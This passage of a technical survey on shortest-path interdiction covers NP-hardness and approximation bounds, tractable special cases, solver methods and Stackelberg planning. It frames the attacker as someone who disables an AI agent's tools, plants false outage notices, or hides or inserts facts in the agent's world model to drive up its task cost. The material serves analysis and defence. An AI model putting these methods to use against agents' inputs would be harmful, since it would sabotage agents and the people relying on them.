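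The gap would close if the attacker could remove fractions of edges, and a short route counted as broken once the fractions removed along it added up to one. In the network with 201 main edges, every short route uses at least 101 of them, so removing 1/101 of each main edge would break every short route, for a total of less than two edges. For ordinary cuts, allowing fractions doesn't reduce the total needed. Fulkerson and Harding's easy version of interdiction also allows partial damage, unlike the all-or-nothing version.

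Raising the agent's cost by the smallest possible amount is still easy, because the attacker only has to cut the routes that are currently shortest, which is a minimum-cut problem. In the refund example, those routes are A1 with B1 and A1 with B2, and the smallest cut is A1. Repeating this step removes A2 and then A3, so it takes three removals to force the agent onto L when two would have been enough. Bazgan and colleagues found that, in networks whose edges all have length one, lengthening the shortest route from 7 to 8 is a polynomial-time problem, but lengthening it from 7 to 9 is NP-hard.

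### A reduction from vertex cover

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate another NP-hard problem into it. *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2007) starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge in a graph. Its construction for one-way edges is short and easy to restate as an agent's task.

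In a small example, a job passes through four stages. Moving it by hand from one stage to the next takes 1 unit of effort, so the manual route takes 3. Each stage also has a tool, numbered 1 to 4, that takes no effort to use. Some pairs of tools share a file format: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. When two tools share a format, the agent can feed the job into the earlier one, pass it to the later one and continue from the later stage, skipping the manual moves in between. Without an attack, the agent goes from tool 1 to tool 2 to tool 4, which takes no effort.

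When an attacker disables two tools, the agent's shortest path has the full length of 3 only if the two remaining tools are incompatible. This happens if the attacker disables tools 2 and 3, because tools 1 and 4 do not share a format. It also happens if the attacker disables 2 and 4. If the attacker disables 1 and 3, the agent can jump from stage 2 to stage 4, and the shortest path has length 1. Each of the other three choices leaves a pair of neighbouring tools working, and the shortest path has length 2.

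In a graph whose nodes are the tools and whose edges are the compatible pairs, the successful attacks are exactly the vertex covers. Conversely, any graph with n nodes can quickly be turned into a job with n stages in which k removals force the full manual cost of n − 1 if and only if the graph has a vertex cover of k nodes. A fast method for interdiction would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, which would imply that P equals NP. Few researchers believe that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

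An interdictor might prefer to remove a manual move or a file transfer instead of a tool. To prevent this, Khachiyan and colleagues replace the edge for each move or transfer with m parallel copies, where m is the number of edges in the network. Breaking the connection then takes m removals, more than it takes to disable every tool.

The hardness does not depend on the zero-length steps in this construction. The proof by Bazgan and colleagues for routes of length 7 and 9 also starts from vertex cover, and every edge in it has length one.

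### From exact answers to approximations

Lee's *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (2016) dates the first proof of NP-hardness to Ball, Golden and Vohra in 1989. Their edges had different removal costs, which can make the problem hard even on a very simple network. Baier and colleagues give the example of a single chain of links. The traveller can cross link i by a way of length zero or a way of length aᵢ, and closing the zero-length way uses aᵢ of the attacker's budget. If the budget is half the sum of all the aᵢ and the goal is to lengthen the route by that same amount, the attacker has to find a subset of the aᵢ that adds up to exactly half the total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

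In 1995, Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber showed that the problem stays hard even when every removal costs the same. Their result left open whether an attacker could efficiently find a set of removals that does close to the maximum damage. For an attacker who wants to run up a bill, a near-optimal set would be good enough.

Khachiyan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor below 2 for the length of the route. Their proof uses a job with three stages, so the manual route has length 2, and puts many tools at each stage. The agent's shortest route has length 2 if the attacker's budget is enough to cover every compatible pair of tools; otherwise some pair survives and the length is 1 or 0. A method with a guaranteed factor below 2 would have to find an attack that forces a length of 2 whenever one exists, because the next best value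 is 1. It would therefore solve vertex cover on graphs whose nodes fall into three groups with no edges inside a group, which is still NP-hard.

The factor of 2 comes from distinguishing a cost of 2 from a cost of 1, so it is modest evidence about large costs. The result also requires edges of length zero. For networks in which every edge has length one, Bazgan and colleagues could rule out only factors below about 4/3.

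The attacker can instead look for the fewest removals that make the shortest route reach a given length. Khachiyan and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution with fewer than 1.36 times the minimum number of removals. That factor was the best then known for vertex cover itself. Baier and colleagues showed the same for a factor of 1.1377, even when the attacker only wants every route to have more than four edges. Khachiyan and colleagues also showed that even with almost 3% more removals than the best attack needs, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about half that attack's effect.

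All these constants are small. Until 2016 nobody had excluded an efficient method that always came within a factor of, say, 3.

### No constant factor

Lee excluded every constant factor. Suppose that some set of k edges exists whose removal would raise the shortest route to length ℓ. In a network with two-way edges, and leaving out constant multipliers, it is NP-hard to find any of the following:

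- k edges whose removal gives a length of ℓ^(2/3);
- √ℓ · k edges whose removal gives the full length ℓ;
- ℓ^(2ε/3) · k edges whose removal gives a length of ℓ^((2+2ε)/3), for a chosen ε between 0 and ½.

The ratio between ℓ and ℓ^(2/3) is ℓ^(1/3), which grows without limit as ℓ does, so every constant factor is ruled out. The last item rules out a constant factor in length even for an attacker who may exceed the budget k by a constant factor.

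The bounds are stronger when the attacker removes nodes instead of edges. With k node removals, an attacker cannot count on reaching a length of even √ℓ, compared with ℓ^(2/3) for edge removals. Even a number of removals proportional to ℓ · k may not be enough for an efficient method to reach the full length ℓ.

The stronger bounds for removing nodes also apply to removing edges in directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of one-way edges without loops. Lee's hard networks consist of layers, with s at one end and t at the other, so one can direct all their edges forward. One can then split each node into an entrance and an exit joined by a single edge, and removing that edge has the same effect as removing the node. This matters for agents because many task plans are acyclic, including the refund example. In Babu and Iyer's planner, too, each tool call adds to the facts the agent has,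 so the agent never returns to an earlier situation.

The table shows the scale for an attack that could raise the shortest route to 1,000, again ignoring constants.

| | Two-way edges | One-way edges, no loops |
|---|---|---|
| Length possible with k removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Length that is NP-hard to find with k removals | 100 | 32 |
| Length that is NP-hard to find with 3.2k removals | 316 | 100 |
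| Removals with which it is still NP-hard to reach 1,000 | 32k | 1,000k |

These figures are not predictions about a network with a best attack of 1,000, because the constants in Lee's construction for two-way edges are so large that no gap appears until the optimum passes about 5,000. A tenfold gap needs an optimum of at least several million. The networks are also enormous and built specifically for the proof. The theorem limits what any efficient method can guarantee across all networks, but it does not show how well a simple method does on a particular catalogue of tools.

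Lee built the hard networks from examples like the road with detours, where blocking the short routes takes much less total damage if edges can be partly damaged than if they must be removed whole. The construction replaces each node with many copies, each labeled with a long string of digits. A small attack can block the short routes by focusing on a single position in the strings and removing the edges where the digits at that position take certain values. This works only if the choices of position fit together across the whole network, and finding such choices amounts to solving a puzzle called a unique game. If the puzzle has no good solution, every attack of similar size leaves a short route open.

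When the goal is to reach a given path length by removing as few edges as possible, existing methods come fairly close to the bound. Chlamtáč and Kolman's *How to Cut a Ball without Separating* describes a method that removes at most about 0.44L times as many edges as necessary, where L is the length limit. Lee's bound for one-way edges is also proportional to L, so only the constant is unsettled. For two-way edges, the bound grows like the square root of L, and the best achievable factor could lie anywhere between that bound and 0.44L.

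### The Unique Games Conjecture

When Lee published these theorems, they depended on an unproved assumption about unique games. In a unique game, every variable takes one of R values, and every rule connects two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, the variables might be clocks, with a rule that one clock must be three hours ahead of another. If some setting satisfies all the rules, it can be found easily by setting one clock, working out the clocks connected to it, and trying a different starting hour if a rule fails. This method fails when a few rules are wrong, because one wrong rule can give wrong values to all the clocks worked out from it.

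In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for any small η there is a number of values R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where at least a share 1 − η of the rules can hold together from games where at most a share η can. With η = 0.01, this means distinguishing games where at least 99% of the rules can hold together from games where at most 1% can. Experts disagreed for two decades about whether the conjecture was true.

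On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof produced by an internal model, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, describes a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into unique games. 3-SAT is the standard NP-hard problem. Its input is a list of switches and a list of rules, each of which specifies positions for three switches. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches matches at least one specified position in every rule. The translation works for any choice of the two error rates, so one can set both to η.

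Lee's proof needs precisely this statement. For interdiction it uses Khot's original conjecture in a form that looks stronger, where one can satisfy every rule attached to nearly all the variables on one side of the game. Khot and Regev had already shown that the two forms are equivalent. One can therefore join the two translations, from 3-SAT to unique games and from unique games to interdiction. A polynomial-time method that beat Lee's bounds would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so the bounds now need only P ≠ NP. (A further theorem of Lee's, about containing fires, uses a stronger variant of the conjecture that is not known to follow from the original.)

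The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood the proof. This does not affect Lee's argument about interdiction, which uses only the statement, not the proof.

The same release contains a separate proof that vertex cover is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 2. The tool-and-stage construction preserves the number of removals, so the hardness factor for approximating the fewest removals rises from 1.36 to 2 without relying on the unique games conjecture. Lee's bound is stronger for long routes, but the new one follows from a much shorter argument.

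For one case with very short routes, the best approximation factor is now known exactly. Chlamtáč and Kolman found a method that makes every route longer than four edges with at most 4/3 times the minimum number of removals. They also showed that the Unique Games Conjecture would make any smaller factor NP-hard to guarantee. With the conjecture proved, 4/3 is the best possible factor unless P = NP. An agent's plan often has only a few steps, so a limit of four edges is closer to practice than a route of length 1,000. At that scale, an efficient attacker can get quite near the optimum.

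### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A second assumption about hard problems was overturned in the same month. NP-hardness implies only that no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP. A method could still be slower than any polynomial but much faster than trying every possibility. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which rules out most methods in that range. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

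OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared the next day, also refutes it. An internal Claude model found the proof, and Anthropic formalised it in Lean. The notation in the title means that the exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Neither result proves that P equals NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0 and still grow faster than every polynomial.

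None of the interdiction bounds described so far used the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The bounds of Khachiyan, Baier, Bazgan and their colleagues assume P ≠ NP, and Lee's now do too. Bazgan and colleagues also list results, based on other assumptions, about how the running time depends on the budget k. Comparing all sets of k edges takes time that grows roughly as the number of edges to the power k. Golovach and Thilikos proved that interdiction is W[1]-hard with respect to k, which is evidence that the exponent has to grow with k whatever the method. That evidence rests on an assumption that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied. The hypothesis's failure removes one of the main reasons for believing the assumption but does not refute it. Another result in the list, which limits how far preprocessing can shrink an interdiction problem, depends on an assumption about NP that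 the failure also does not refute.

The refutation does remove the support for more precise claims about running time. The hypothesis implied that solving vertex cover on n nodes takes time exponential in n. Combined with the tool-and-stage construction, it also implied that finding the best attack takes, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of edges open to attack. The hypothesis can no longer support that conclusion or any estimate of how fast the exponent must grow with k.

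In practice, neither algorithm helps the attacker. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the main version of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in the appendix, does the same whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the rules of a 3-SAT problem), a number with more than 39,000 digits. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, gives a threshold of 10^10000 variables for Anthropic's algorithm. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer could store an interdiction problem large enough to reach any of these thresholds.

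## When can the most damaging set be computed after all?

The hardness proofs concern an attacker who can target any whole edges within one overall budget, in a network of any shape. Many attackers have less freedom, and many task networks have a simple shape. Several of these restrictions make the worst attack easy to compute. Where none of them applies, general-purpose software still finds the exact optimum on networks of about a hundred nodes, often in seconds.

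### A separate limit at each node

The most damaging set can be computed exactly when the attacker can block up to p of the edges leaving each node, with no overall limit. *Extending Dijkstra's Algorithm to Maximize the Shortest Path*, by Khachiyan, Gurvich and Zhao, shows how to do this with a small change to Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths.

The method works backwards from the destination t, which has the value 0. Once a node's value is final, each edge leading into it gives the node where that edge starts a candidate value, equal to the edge's length plus the final value. An ordinary shortest-path search uses the lowest candidate at each node. This method skips the p lowest, since the attacker would block those edges, and uses the next one. It then finalizes the lowest value that is not yet final, and repeats. Final values never need to be revised because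 no edge has a negative length, so a later candidate can't be lower than a final value.

In the refund example with p = 1, B1 and B2 each offer 1 at u. The method ignores one of them, takes the other and gives u the value 1. The offers at s are then 2, 3 and 4 through the three look-ups and 10 through L, and ignoring the lowest leaves 3. This attacker has blocked A1 and one payment tool, two edges in all, but an attacker who could spend both removals at u would force a cost of 10. Under an overall budget, each removal at u is one fewer at s, and weighing such trade-offs across a whole network is what makes the problem hard. Per-node budgets have no such trade-offs. (Models of decisions with random outcomes often limit the adversary separately in each state for the same reason.)

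A per-node budget suits an attacker who can corrupt a few options at every step. An agent may read a new list at each step, such as search results or a menu of tools, and the attacker may be able to insert p false outage notices into each list. The damage then grows with the number of steps. If a task has ten steps, each with one option of length 1 and another of length 2, blocking the shorter option at each step raises the total length from 10 to 20.

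An agent that knows p can also keep its route no longer than the computed value without knowing in advance which edges the attacker has blocked. At each node it takes the open edge with the lowest offer. At least one of the node's p + 1 best edges is open, so the rest of the route is never longer than the node's value. The Canadian traveller has no strategy this simple, because the closures may all lie on one stretch of road.

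The per-node answer also gives an upper bound on z\*(k) that is quick to compute. Any set of k edges includes at most k that leave the same node, so an attacker who can remove k edges at every node can do at least as much damage as one who can remove k edges overall. In the refund example, the bound for k = 1 is 3, which equals z\*(1). For k = 2 the bound is useless, because an attacker who can block two edges at every node leaves no route.

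### Delay in small amounts

Fulkerson and Harding's attacker has a limited budget and uses it up in proportion to the delay added. This resembles flooding online tools with traffic, where slightly more traffic causes slightly longer waits. With a budget of two units in the refund example, the attacker can raise the cost to 3.5 by adding 1.5 to A1 and 0.5 to A2. Both look-ups then cost 2.5, and the payment adds 1.

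A short argument shows why two units can't achieve more. Take F routes that share no edge, and let C_F be the smallest total length that F such routes can have. Each unit of delay lengthens at most one of these routes, so b units raise their total length to at most C_F + b. The shortest of the routes is no longer than their average, so the attacker can't force a length above

$$\min_{F}\ \frac{b+C_F}{F}.$$

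In the refund example, C₁ = 2, C₂ = 5 and C₃ = 15. For b = 2, the three ratios are 4, 3.5 and about 5.7, so the limit is the lowest, 3.5. Finding C_F is a minimum-cost flow problem, and minimum-cost flow theory guarantees that the attacker can reach the lowest ratio. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) describes the best attack as one that equalises a family of tied shortest paths across a minimum cut.

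Returns now diminish, whereas removing whole edges could bring increasing returns. The first unit of delay adds 1 to the agent's cost. A1 and A2 are then tied, so the attacker has to slow two edges at once, and each further unit adds only a half. Raising the cost to 10 takes 15 units. At that point L is tied as well, and each further unit adds a third.

The result applies only to real delays. If the attacker merely exaggerates the reported costs by two units in total, it can at most make A1 look worse than A2, and the agent's realised cost is 3.

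### Small budgets and short plans

A useful attack must remove at least one edge of the current shortest path, because otherwise the agent keeps using that path. A search can therefore try removing each edge of that path in turn, find the new shortest path in each case, and repeat the process on the new path until the budget runs out. If no path along the way has more than ten edges, a budget of three leads to at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases, compared with 166,167,000 possible sets of three edges in a network of 1,000 edges.

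In the refund example with k = 2, the shortest path is A1 and B1. Removing A1 makes A2 and B1 the shortest path. Removing A2 next gives a length of 4, and removing B1 instead gives 3. Removing B1 first makes A1 and B2 the shortest path. Removing A1 next gives 3, and removing B2 instead gives 10. The search finds the best pair, B1 and B2, after four cases instead of fifteen. Unlike greedy choice, it follows the branch that starts with B1, although removing B1 alone doesn't lengthen the shortest path. An attacker who can run a copy of the planner doesn't need a map of the network, because the search uses only the plan the agent would choose after each removal.

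The search suits agents whose plans are short. If a robot's route passes through 300 junctions, a budget of three already means about 27 million cases, which a computer can still handle on a small map.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on certain chosen quantities. Golovach and Thilikos used this search to show that interdiction is fixed-parameter tractable in the budget k and the target length ℓ together. Bazgan and colleagues put the number of cases at (ℓ − 1)^k when all lengths are positive whole numbers, since a path shorter than ℓ then has at most ℓ − 1 edges. Neither quantity is enough alone, given the earlier hardness results for the budget and for a target length of 9.

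The number of exits at each node also matters. An attacker who can remove every edge at s can cut the agent off, so only smaller budgets are interesting. On a street grid with four exits per junction, those are budgets of at most three. For any fixed number of exits, even trying every set takes polynomial time.

### Networks with a simple shape

The refund example is a series-parallel network, a class for which the most damaging set is easy to compute for any budget. Such a network can be built from single edges by repeatedly joining two parts, either end to end or side by side between the same two endpoints. Workflows often look like this, with fixed steps in sequence and several interchangeable tools for each step. Bazgan and colleagues describe an algorithm that works up from the smallest parts and records the greatest shortest-path length an attacker can force in each part with each number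 of removals.

| Part of the refund network | 0 removals | 1 removal | 2 removals | 3 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and A3 side by side | 1 | 2 | 3 | blocked |
| B1 and B2 side by side | 1 | 1 | blocked | blocked |
| A look-up, then a payment | 2 | 3 | blocked | blocked |
| L | 10 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Whole network | 2 | 3 | 10 | blocked |

For parts joined end to end, the algorithm adds the lengths. For parts side by side, it takes the shorter length, since the agent will choose the shorter route. In both cases it tries every way of splitting the removals between the parts and keeps the split that is best for the attacker. With two removals, for example, the attacker can block the look-up-and-payment part completely and leave L untouched, which gives 10. The running time is proportional to the number of edges times k². The method also handles edges with different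 removal costs, as in the chain of links that encodes the partition problem. Such a chain is hard only when the removal costs and the budget are very large numbers.

A robot's map of streets or a single floor of a building is usually planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges. Pan and Schild (2018), in *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs*, proved that shortest-path interdiction with one-way edges is still strongly NP-complete on planar networks. It is therefore hard even when all the lengths and removal costs are small numbers. Blocking as much traffic as possible is much easier on these networks. An algorithm by Phillips does it in time polynomial in the size of the network and the size of the numbers.

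Planarity does help when routes are short. Kolman showed that interdiction on planar networks is fixed-parameter tractable in the target length alone, whatever the budget. A robot crossing a few junctions is therefore easier to analyse than an agent with an equally short plan and an arbitrary network of tools. Dvořák and Knop found a similar result for networks with low treewidth, a measure of how closely a network resembles a tree, when the target length is also small and every edge has length one.

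Other tractable classes are narrower. Bazgan and colleagues solve the problem in linear time when every edge has length one and every node lies within two edges of every other. It becomes NP-hard again if some pairs are three edges apart. *Assistance and Interdiction Problems on Interval Graphs* (2021) gives a method for networks whose nodes are intervals on a line, with an edge between any two that overlap. The method's running time grows as the fourth power of the number of intervals.

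### One maximisation in place of two moves

For networks without helpful structure, Israeli and Wood turned the two-move game into a single optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Combining the two moves is difficult because the attacker maximises a quantity that the agent minimises. Israeli and Wood's first method therefore rewrites the agent's problem as a maximisation too.

For a fixed attack x, the length of the agent's best path from s to t is the optimal value of a linear program, the dual of the shortest-path problem. This program gives every node v a number π_v, with π_s = 0, and maximizes π_t under the constraint that along every edge from u to v, the number rises by no more than the edge's length, including any delay. Adding up the constraints along any path from s to t shows that π_t is at most the length of that path, so π_t can't exceed the length of the shortest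 one. Setting each π_v to the true distance from s to v satisfies every constraint and makes π_t equal to that length.

The attacker and the agent's rewritten problem now both maximise, so one can merge them:

$$\max_{x,\pi}\ \pi_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_s=0,\quad \pi_v-\pi_u\le c_{uv}+d_{uv}x_{uv}\ \text{ for every edge }(u,v),$$
$$\sum x_{uv}\le k,\qquad x_{uv}\in\{0,1\}.$$

This is a mixed-integer program, since the x values must be 0 or 1 and the π values can be any numbers. A solver first drops the 0-or-1 requirement and lets an attack hit a fraction of an edge, which gives a ceiling on what any attack can achieve. It then fixes one x at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, computes a new ceiling for each, and keeps splitting the branches in the same way. It discards any branch whose ceiling is no higher than what the best attack found so far achieves.

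If fractions are allowed and every edge has the same delay d, the problem is again Fulkerson and Harding's, with kd units of delay to distribute and at most d on any one edge. Their formula shows why the size of the artificial delay matters so much when it stands for removal. Israeli and Wood suggested the number of nodes times the length of the longest edge, which is 3 × 10 = 30 in the refund example. For k = 2, the attacker then has 60 units and the ceiling is (60 + 15)/3 = 25, although the true optimum is 10. A delay of 8 is just enough to represent removal and lowers the ceiling to about 10.3, so the solver can discard far more branches.

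Croella and colleagues compute small but safe delays from routes that an attacker can't break all at once. The refund example has three routes, no two of which share an edge, with lengths 2, 3 and 10. Two removals leave at least one route open, so the agent never needs a route longer than 10. The shortest route through B1 has length 2, so a delay of 8 on B1 raises it to 10.

### Ruling out attacks one path at a time

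Israeli and Wood's second method applies Benders decomposition, a general way of splitting large optimisation problems. It solves a master problem to choose an attack, then runs an ordinary shortest-path search to find the agent's best reply. If the reply is the path P, then no attack x can force a length above the sum of c_e + d_e x_e over the edges of P, because P remains available at that length. The method adds this limit to the master problem and solves it again to find the attack that looks best under all the limits so far. The master problem's estimate is an upper bound on the greatest length an attack can force, and the longest reply found so far is a lower bound. The search ends when the two bounds are equal.

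When removal is represented by a large artificial delay, these limits are as loose as the ceilings in the single program. Israeli and Wood therefore recommended a version without delays for removals. Suppose the best attack so far forces a length of 4, and the agent's reply to some proposed attack is a path no longer than 4. Any better attack must remove at least one edge of that path, or the agent could still use it. Israeli and Wood called this kind of requirement a supervalid inequality. It may exclude attacks that are no better than the best one found, but it never excludes a better one. *Logic-Based Benders Decomposition for Wildfire Suppression* (2022) uses a similar observation to plan how to contain fires.

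The refund example with k = 2 takes five proposals:

| Proposed attack | Agent's reply | Best length so far | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A1, B1 (length 2) | 2 | remove A1 or B1 |
| A1 and B1 | A2, B2 (length 3) | 3 | remove A2 or B2 |
| A1 and A2 | A3, B1 (length 4) | 4 | remove A3 or B1 |
| B1 and A2 | A1, B2 (length 2) | 4 | remove A1 or B2 |
| B1 and B2 | L (length 10) | 10 | remove L |

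No two edges satisfy all five rules, because the first, second and last rules share no edges with one another and so require three removals. This proves that 10 is the optimum without checking the other pairs.

If attacks add real delays instead of removing edges, a stronger rule sometimes applies. Suppose the reply is a path of length 10, each hit adds 5, and the best attack so far forces a length of 18. One hit on this path would raise its length to only 15, so a better attack needs at least two hits on it.

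Several attacks, or several replies, may be equally good, and a defender may want to know about more than one. In *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition*, Viens, Hart and Ferris (2025) adapted the decomposition to list these alternatives, using Israeli and Wood's problem as an example. They also looked for nearly optimal routes, which is useful when the edge lengths are only estimates.

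### What current solvers manage

According to Pan and Schild, Israeli and Wood's decomposition was efficient on networks with up to a few thousand nodes. In 2026, Croella and colleagues retested the methods with Gurobi 13, a commercial solver, on newly generated grids of the kind Israeli and Wood had used. Edge lengths ranged from 1 to 10, and there were five grids for each combination of size and budget. The table gives geometric mean times in seconds for the version without delays and for the single program with Croella and colleagues' improved delays.

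| Grid | Budget k | Ruling out paths | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 × 7 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 1.4 | 40.7 |
| 12 × 12 | 5 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 12 × 12 | 10 | 6.8 | 373.1 |

Both methods solved every grid. A 12 × 12 grid has 264 pairs of neighbouring nodes, so there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten of them, but the faster method found the best choice and proved it optimal in about seven seconds. The grids were random, unlike the networks in the hardness proofs, so these times are little guide to how long a network designed to be difficult would take. The times do suggest that an attacker who knows an agent's network of about a hundred situations could usually compute the worst attack exactly.

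An attacker may also want to harm many tasks at once, for instance by disabling tools that a fleet of agents shares. Croella and colleagues cover this case by maximising the sum of shortest-path lengths over many pairs of starting points and destinations. Removals again reinforce each other. In their five-node example, removing one edge adds 19 to the total and removing another adds 14, but removing both adds 39.

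The ranking of the methods reverses here. With every pair of nodes included, the single program solved 116 of 124 networks within half an hour each, while ruling out paths solved 13. An attack can increase a sum over many tasks by lengthening the shortest path for just one of them. Each new rule therefore requires only that the attack remove an edge somewhere on a large collection of paths, which excludes very few attacks. The single program needed the improved delays to do this well. On a larger set of 229 networks with up to 100 nodes and budgets of 2 to 6, it solved 190 with them and 52 with Israeli and Wood's uniform delay. On the networks where the solver could compute every initial ceiling, the ceiling averaged 4.6% above the best known value with the improved delays and 102.5% above it with the uniform delay.

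For larger networks, an upper bound on the length of the agent's route after an attack may be enough. In any collection of routes where no two share an edge, an attacker with k removals can break at most k, so the agent never needs a route longer than the (k + 1)th shortest in the collection. In the refund example, the routes of length 2, 3 and 10 give bounds of 3 for k = 1 and 10 for k = 2, both exact. Engelhardt's April 2026 conference talk, *Shortest Path Interdiction and Solution Diversity*, extends this idea to attacks that lengthen edges and gives a polynomial-time method for computing the bounds for every budget at once. On random grids and the road network of Rome, these bounds were about 10% too high on average and sometimes exact.

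The ceilings aren't always exact, because Menger's theorem fails for routes of limited length. On the road of three main edges with detours, this method can't give a ceiling below 5 for one removal, although the true optimum is 4.

### Attacks chosen at random

So far the agent has chosen its route knowing which edges the attacker hit. *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (Holzmann, 2019) also studies an attacker who chooses at random which edges to hit. The agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome, and takes the route with the lowest expected cost. Ticket inspections on public transport work like this, since regular passengers learn how often inspectors check each line but not where they are today.

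Randomness can make the attack much worse for the agent. Suppose that the attacker can add a delay of 30 to any two edges of the refund example. If the agent sees the delays before choosing a route, it can always find one of length 10 or less. Now suppose that the agent must choose first, and that the attacker hits B1 and B2 with probability 22/30 each, L with probability 1/2 and A1 with probability 1/30. These probabilities add up to two, so the attacker can arrange to hit exactly two edges every time. The routes through A1 and A2 and the manual route L each have an expected length of 25, and the route through A3 has an expected length of 26, so the agent can't get an expected length below 25.

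This is the same 25 that appeared as a misleading ceiling in the single program. An attacker can't hit "half of L" if each edge is either hit or spared in full view of the agent, but a random attack can hit L half the time. So when every hit adds a fixed delay, finding the best random attack is the easy problem with fractions allowed. Holzmann proved that the problem becomes strongly NP-hard if repeated hits on the same edge have either a growing or a shrinking effect.

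The agent in this model commits to a whole route in advance. If a refund agent could instead switch to B2 when it finds B1 stalled, its expected cost could be lower than 25, because B2 is sometimes unaffected.

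## What happens when the planning graph is too large to write down or outcomes are uncertain?

The methods above take a list of nodes and edges as input. Planning software rarely works from such a list because it would be too long. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in 2³⁰ ways (more than a billion), and each combination would need its own node. A planner instead starts from the facts and the rules for how actions change them, and builds only the parts of the graph it needs. An attacker looking for the most damaging corruption of an agent's world model has to start from the same short description.

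### Facts and rules instead of a drawn graph

A classical planning task consists of a set of facts, those that hold at the start, those that must hold at the end, and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), and effects (facts it adds or deletes). The refund example needs eight facts. Six record whether each tool or route works, and the other two are "ID known" and "refund issued".

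| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "A1 works" | adds "ID known" | 1 |
| A2 | "A2 works" | adds "ID known" | 2 |
| A3 | "A3 works" | adds "ID known" | 3 |
| B1 or B2 | "ID known", and the tool works | adds "refund issued" | 1 |
| L | "L works" | adds "refund issued" | 10 |

Eight facts allow 256 situations, though an agent that starts with everything working can only ever be in four of them.

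One action in the rules can stand for a huge number of edges in the graph. With thirty true-or-false facts, an agent can use an action with two preconditions in 2²⁸ situations, about 268 million. One false outage notice removes all those edges at once, so it makes more sense to measure the attacker's budget in actions or facts than in edges.

### An attacker who also plans

*Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) restates interdiction in terms of rules. A leader takes a sequence of actions that change the facts, and a follower then finds the lowest-cost plan from the resulting situation. The leader wants to keep its own cost low and make the follower's high. Speicher and colleagues look for the Pareto frontier instead of fixing a budget. The frontier contains every outcome in which the leader could not reduce its own cost without also reducing the follower's.

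Suppose the leader can delete any of the six "works" facts at a cost of 1 each. The frontier then has four outcomes. Spending 0, 1 or 2 makes the refund cost 2, 3 or 10 respectively, and spending 3 leaves no plan, exactly as in ordinary interdiction. The rules can also describe attacks that take several steps. If the leader must steal a password, at a cost of 1, before it can disable either payment tool, then spending 2 raises the refund's cost only to 4, and raising it to 10 takes 3.

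The basic algorithm runs an optimal planner on each situation the leader can create. Like the search used when the budget is small and the network is written out in full, it saves work by concentrating on attacks that disrupt the follower's current best plan.

Speicher and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,263 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. In the transport tasks, the leader closes roads, and in one version it must travel to a road before closing it. In tasks based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a few extra walls usually made the puzzle unsolvable, and the algorithm finished at least 80% of these tasks. In two of the three transport domains, it finished very few tasks, even when the leader had few roads to choose from, because computing a single optimal reply took too long.

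Replacing the optimal planner with a fast one that accepts any workable plan raised the share finished in those two domains to about 90% for the smallest sets of roads, but the share fell steadily as the sets grew. The fast planner sometimes missed the follower's optimal plan and so overstated the damage. The area under the frontier was about 10% too large on average, and twice the correct size in one domain. *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021) later cut the number of follower tasks and the time per task by reusing information between them.

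A Stackelberg leader changes the facts, but an attacker who corrupts a world model usually changes only what the agent reads. If preconditions only ever require facts to be true, hiding a true fact from the agent does as much damage as deleting it, just as a false blockage does as much damage as a real one on a network that is written out in full.

This doesn't hold if an action requires a fact to be false. If the payment tools reject orders that are under review, hiding the review makes B1 look usable when it isn't. The same is true if the attacker adds a false fact. If the agent wrongly reads that it already has the customer's ID, it plans to call B1 for 1, and the call fails. Stackelberg planning doesn't quantify the damage in either case.

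### How much harder the attack is than the plan

*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) compares the follower's problem with the leader's under various restrictions on the rules. In the table, Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that contains NP and is probably larger. Every entry except P means the problem is among the hardest in its class.

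| Restriction | Follower's question | Follower's problem | Leader's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | cheapest plan | PSPACE | PSPACE |
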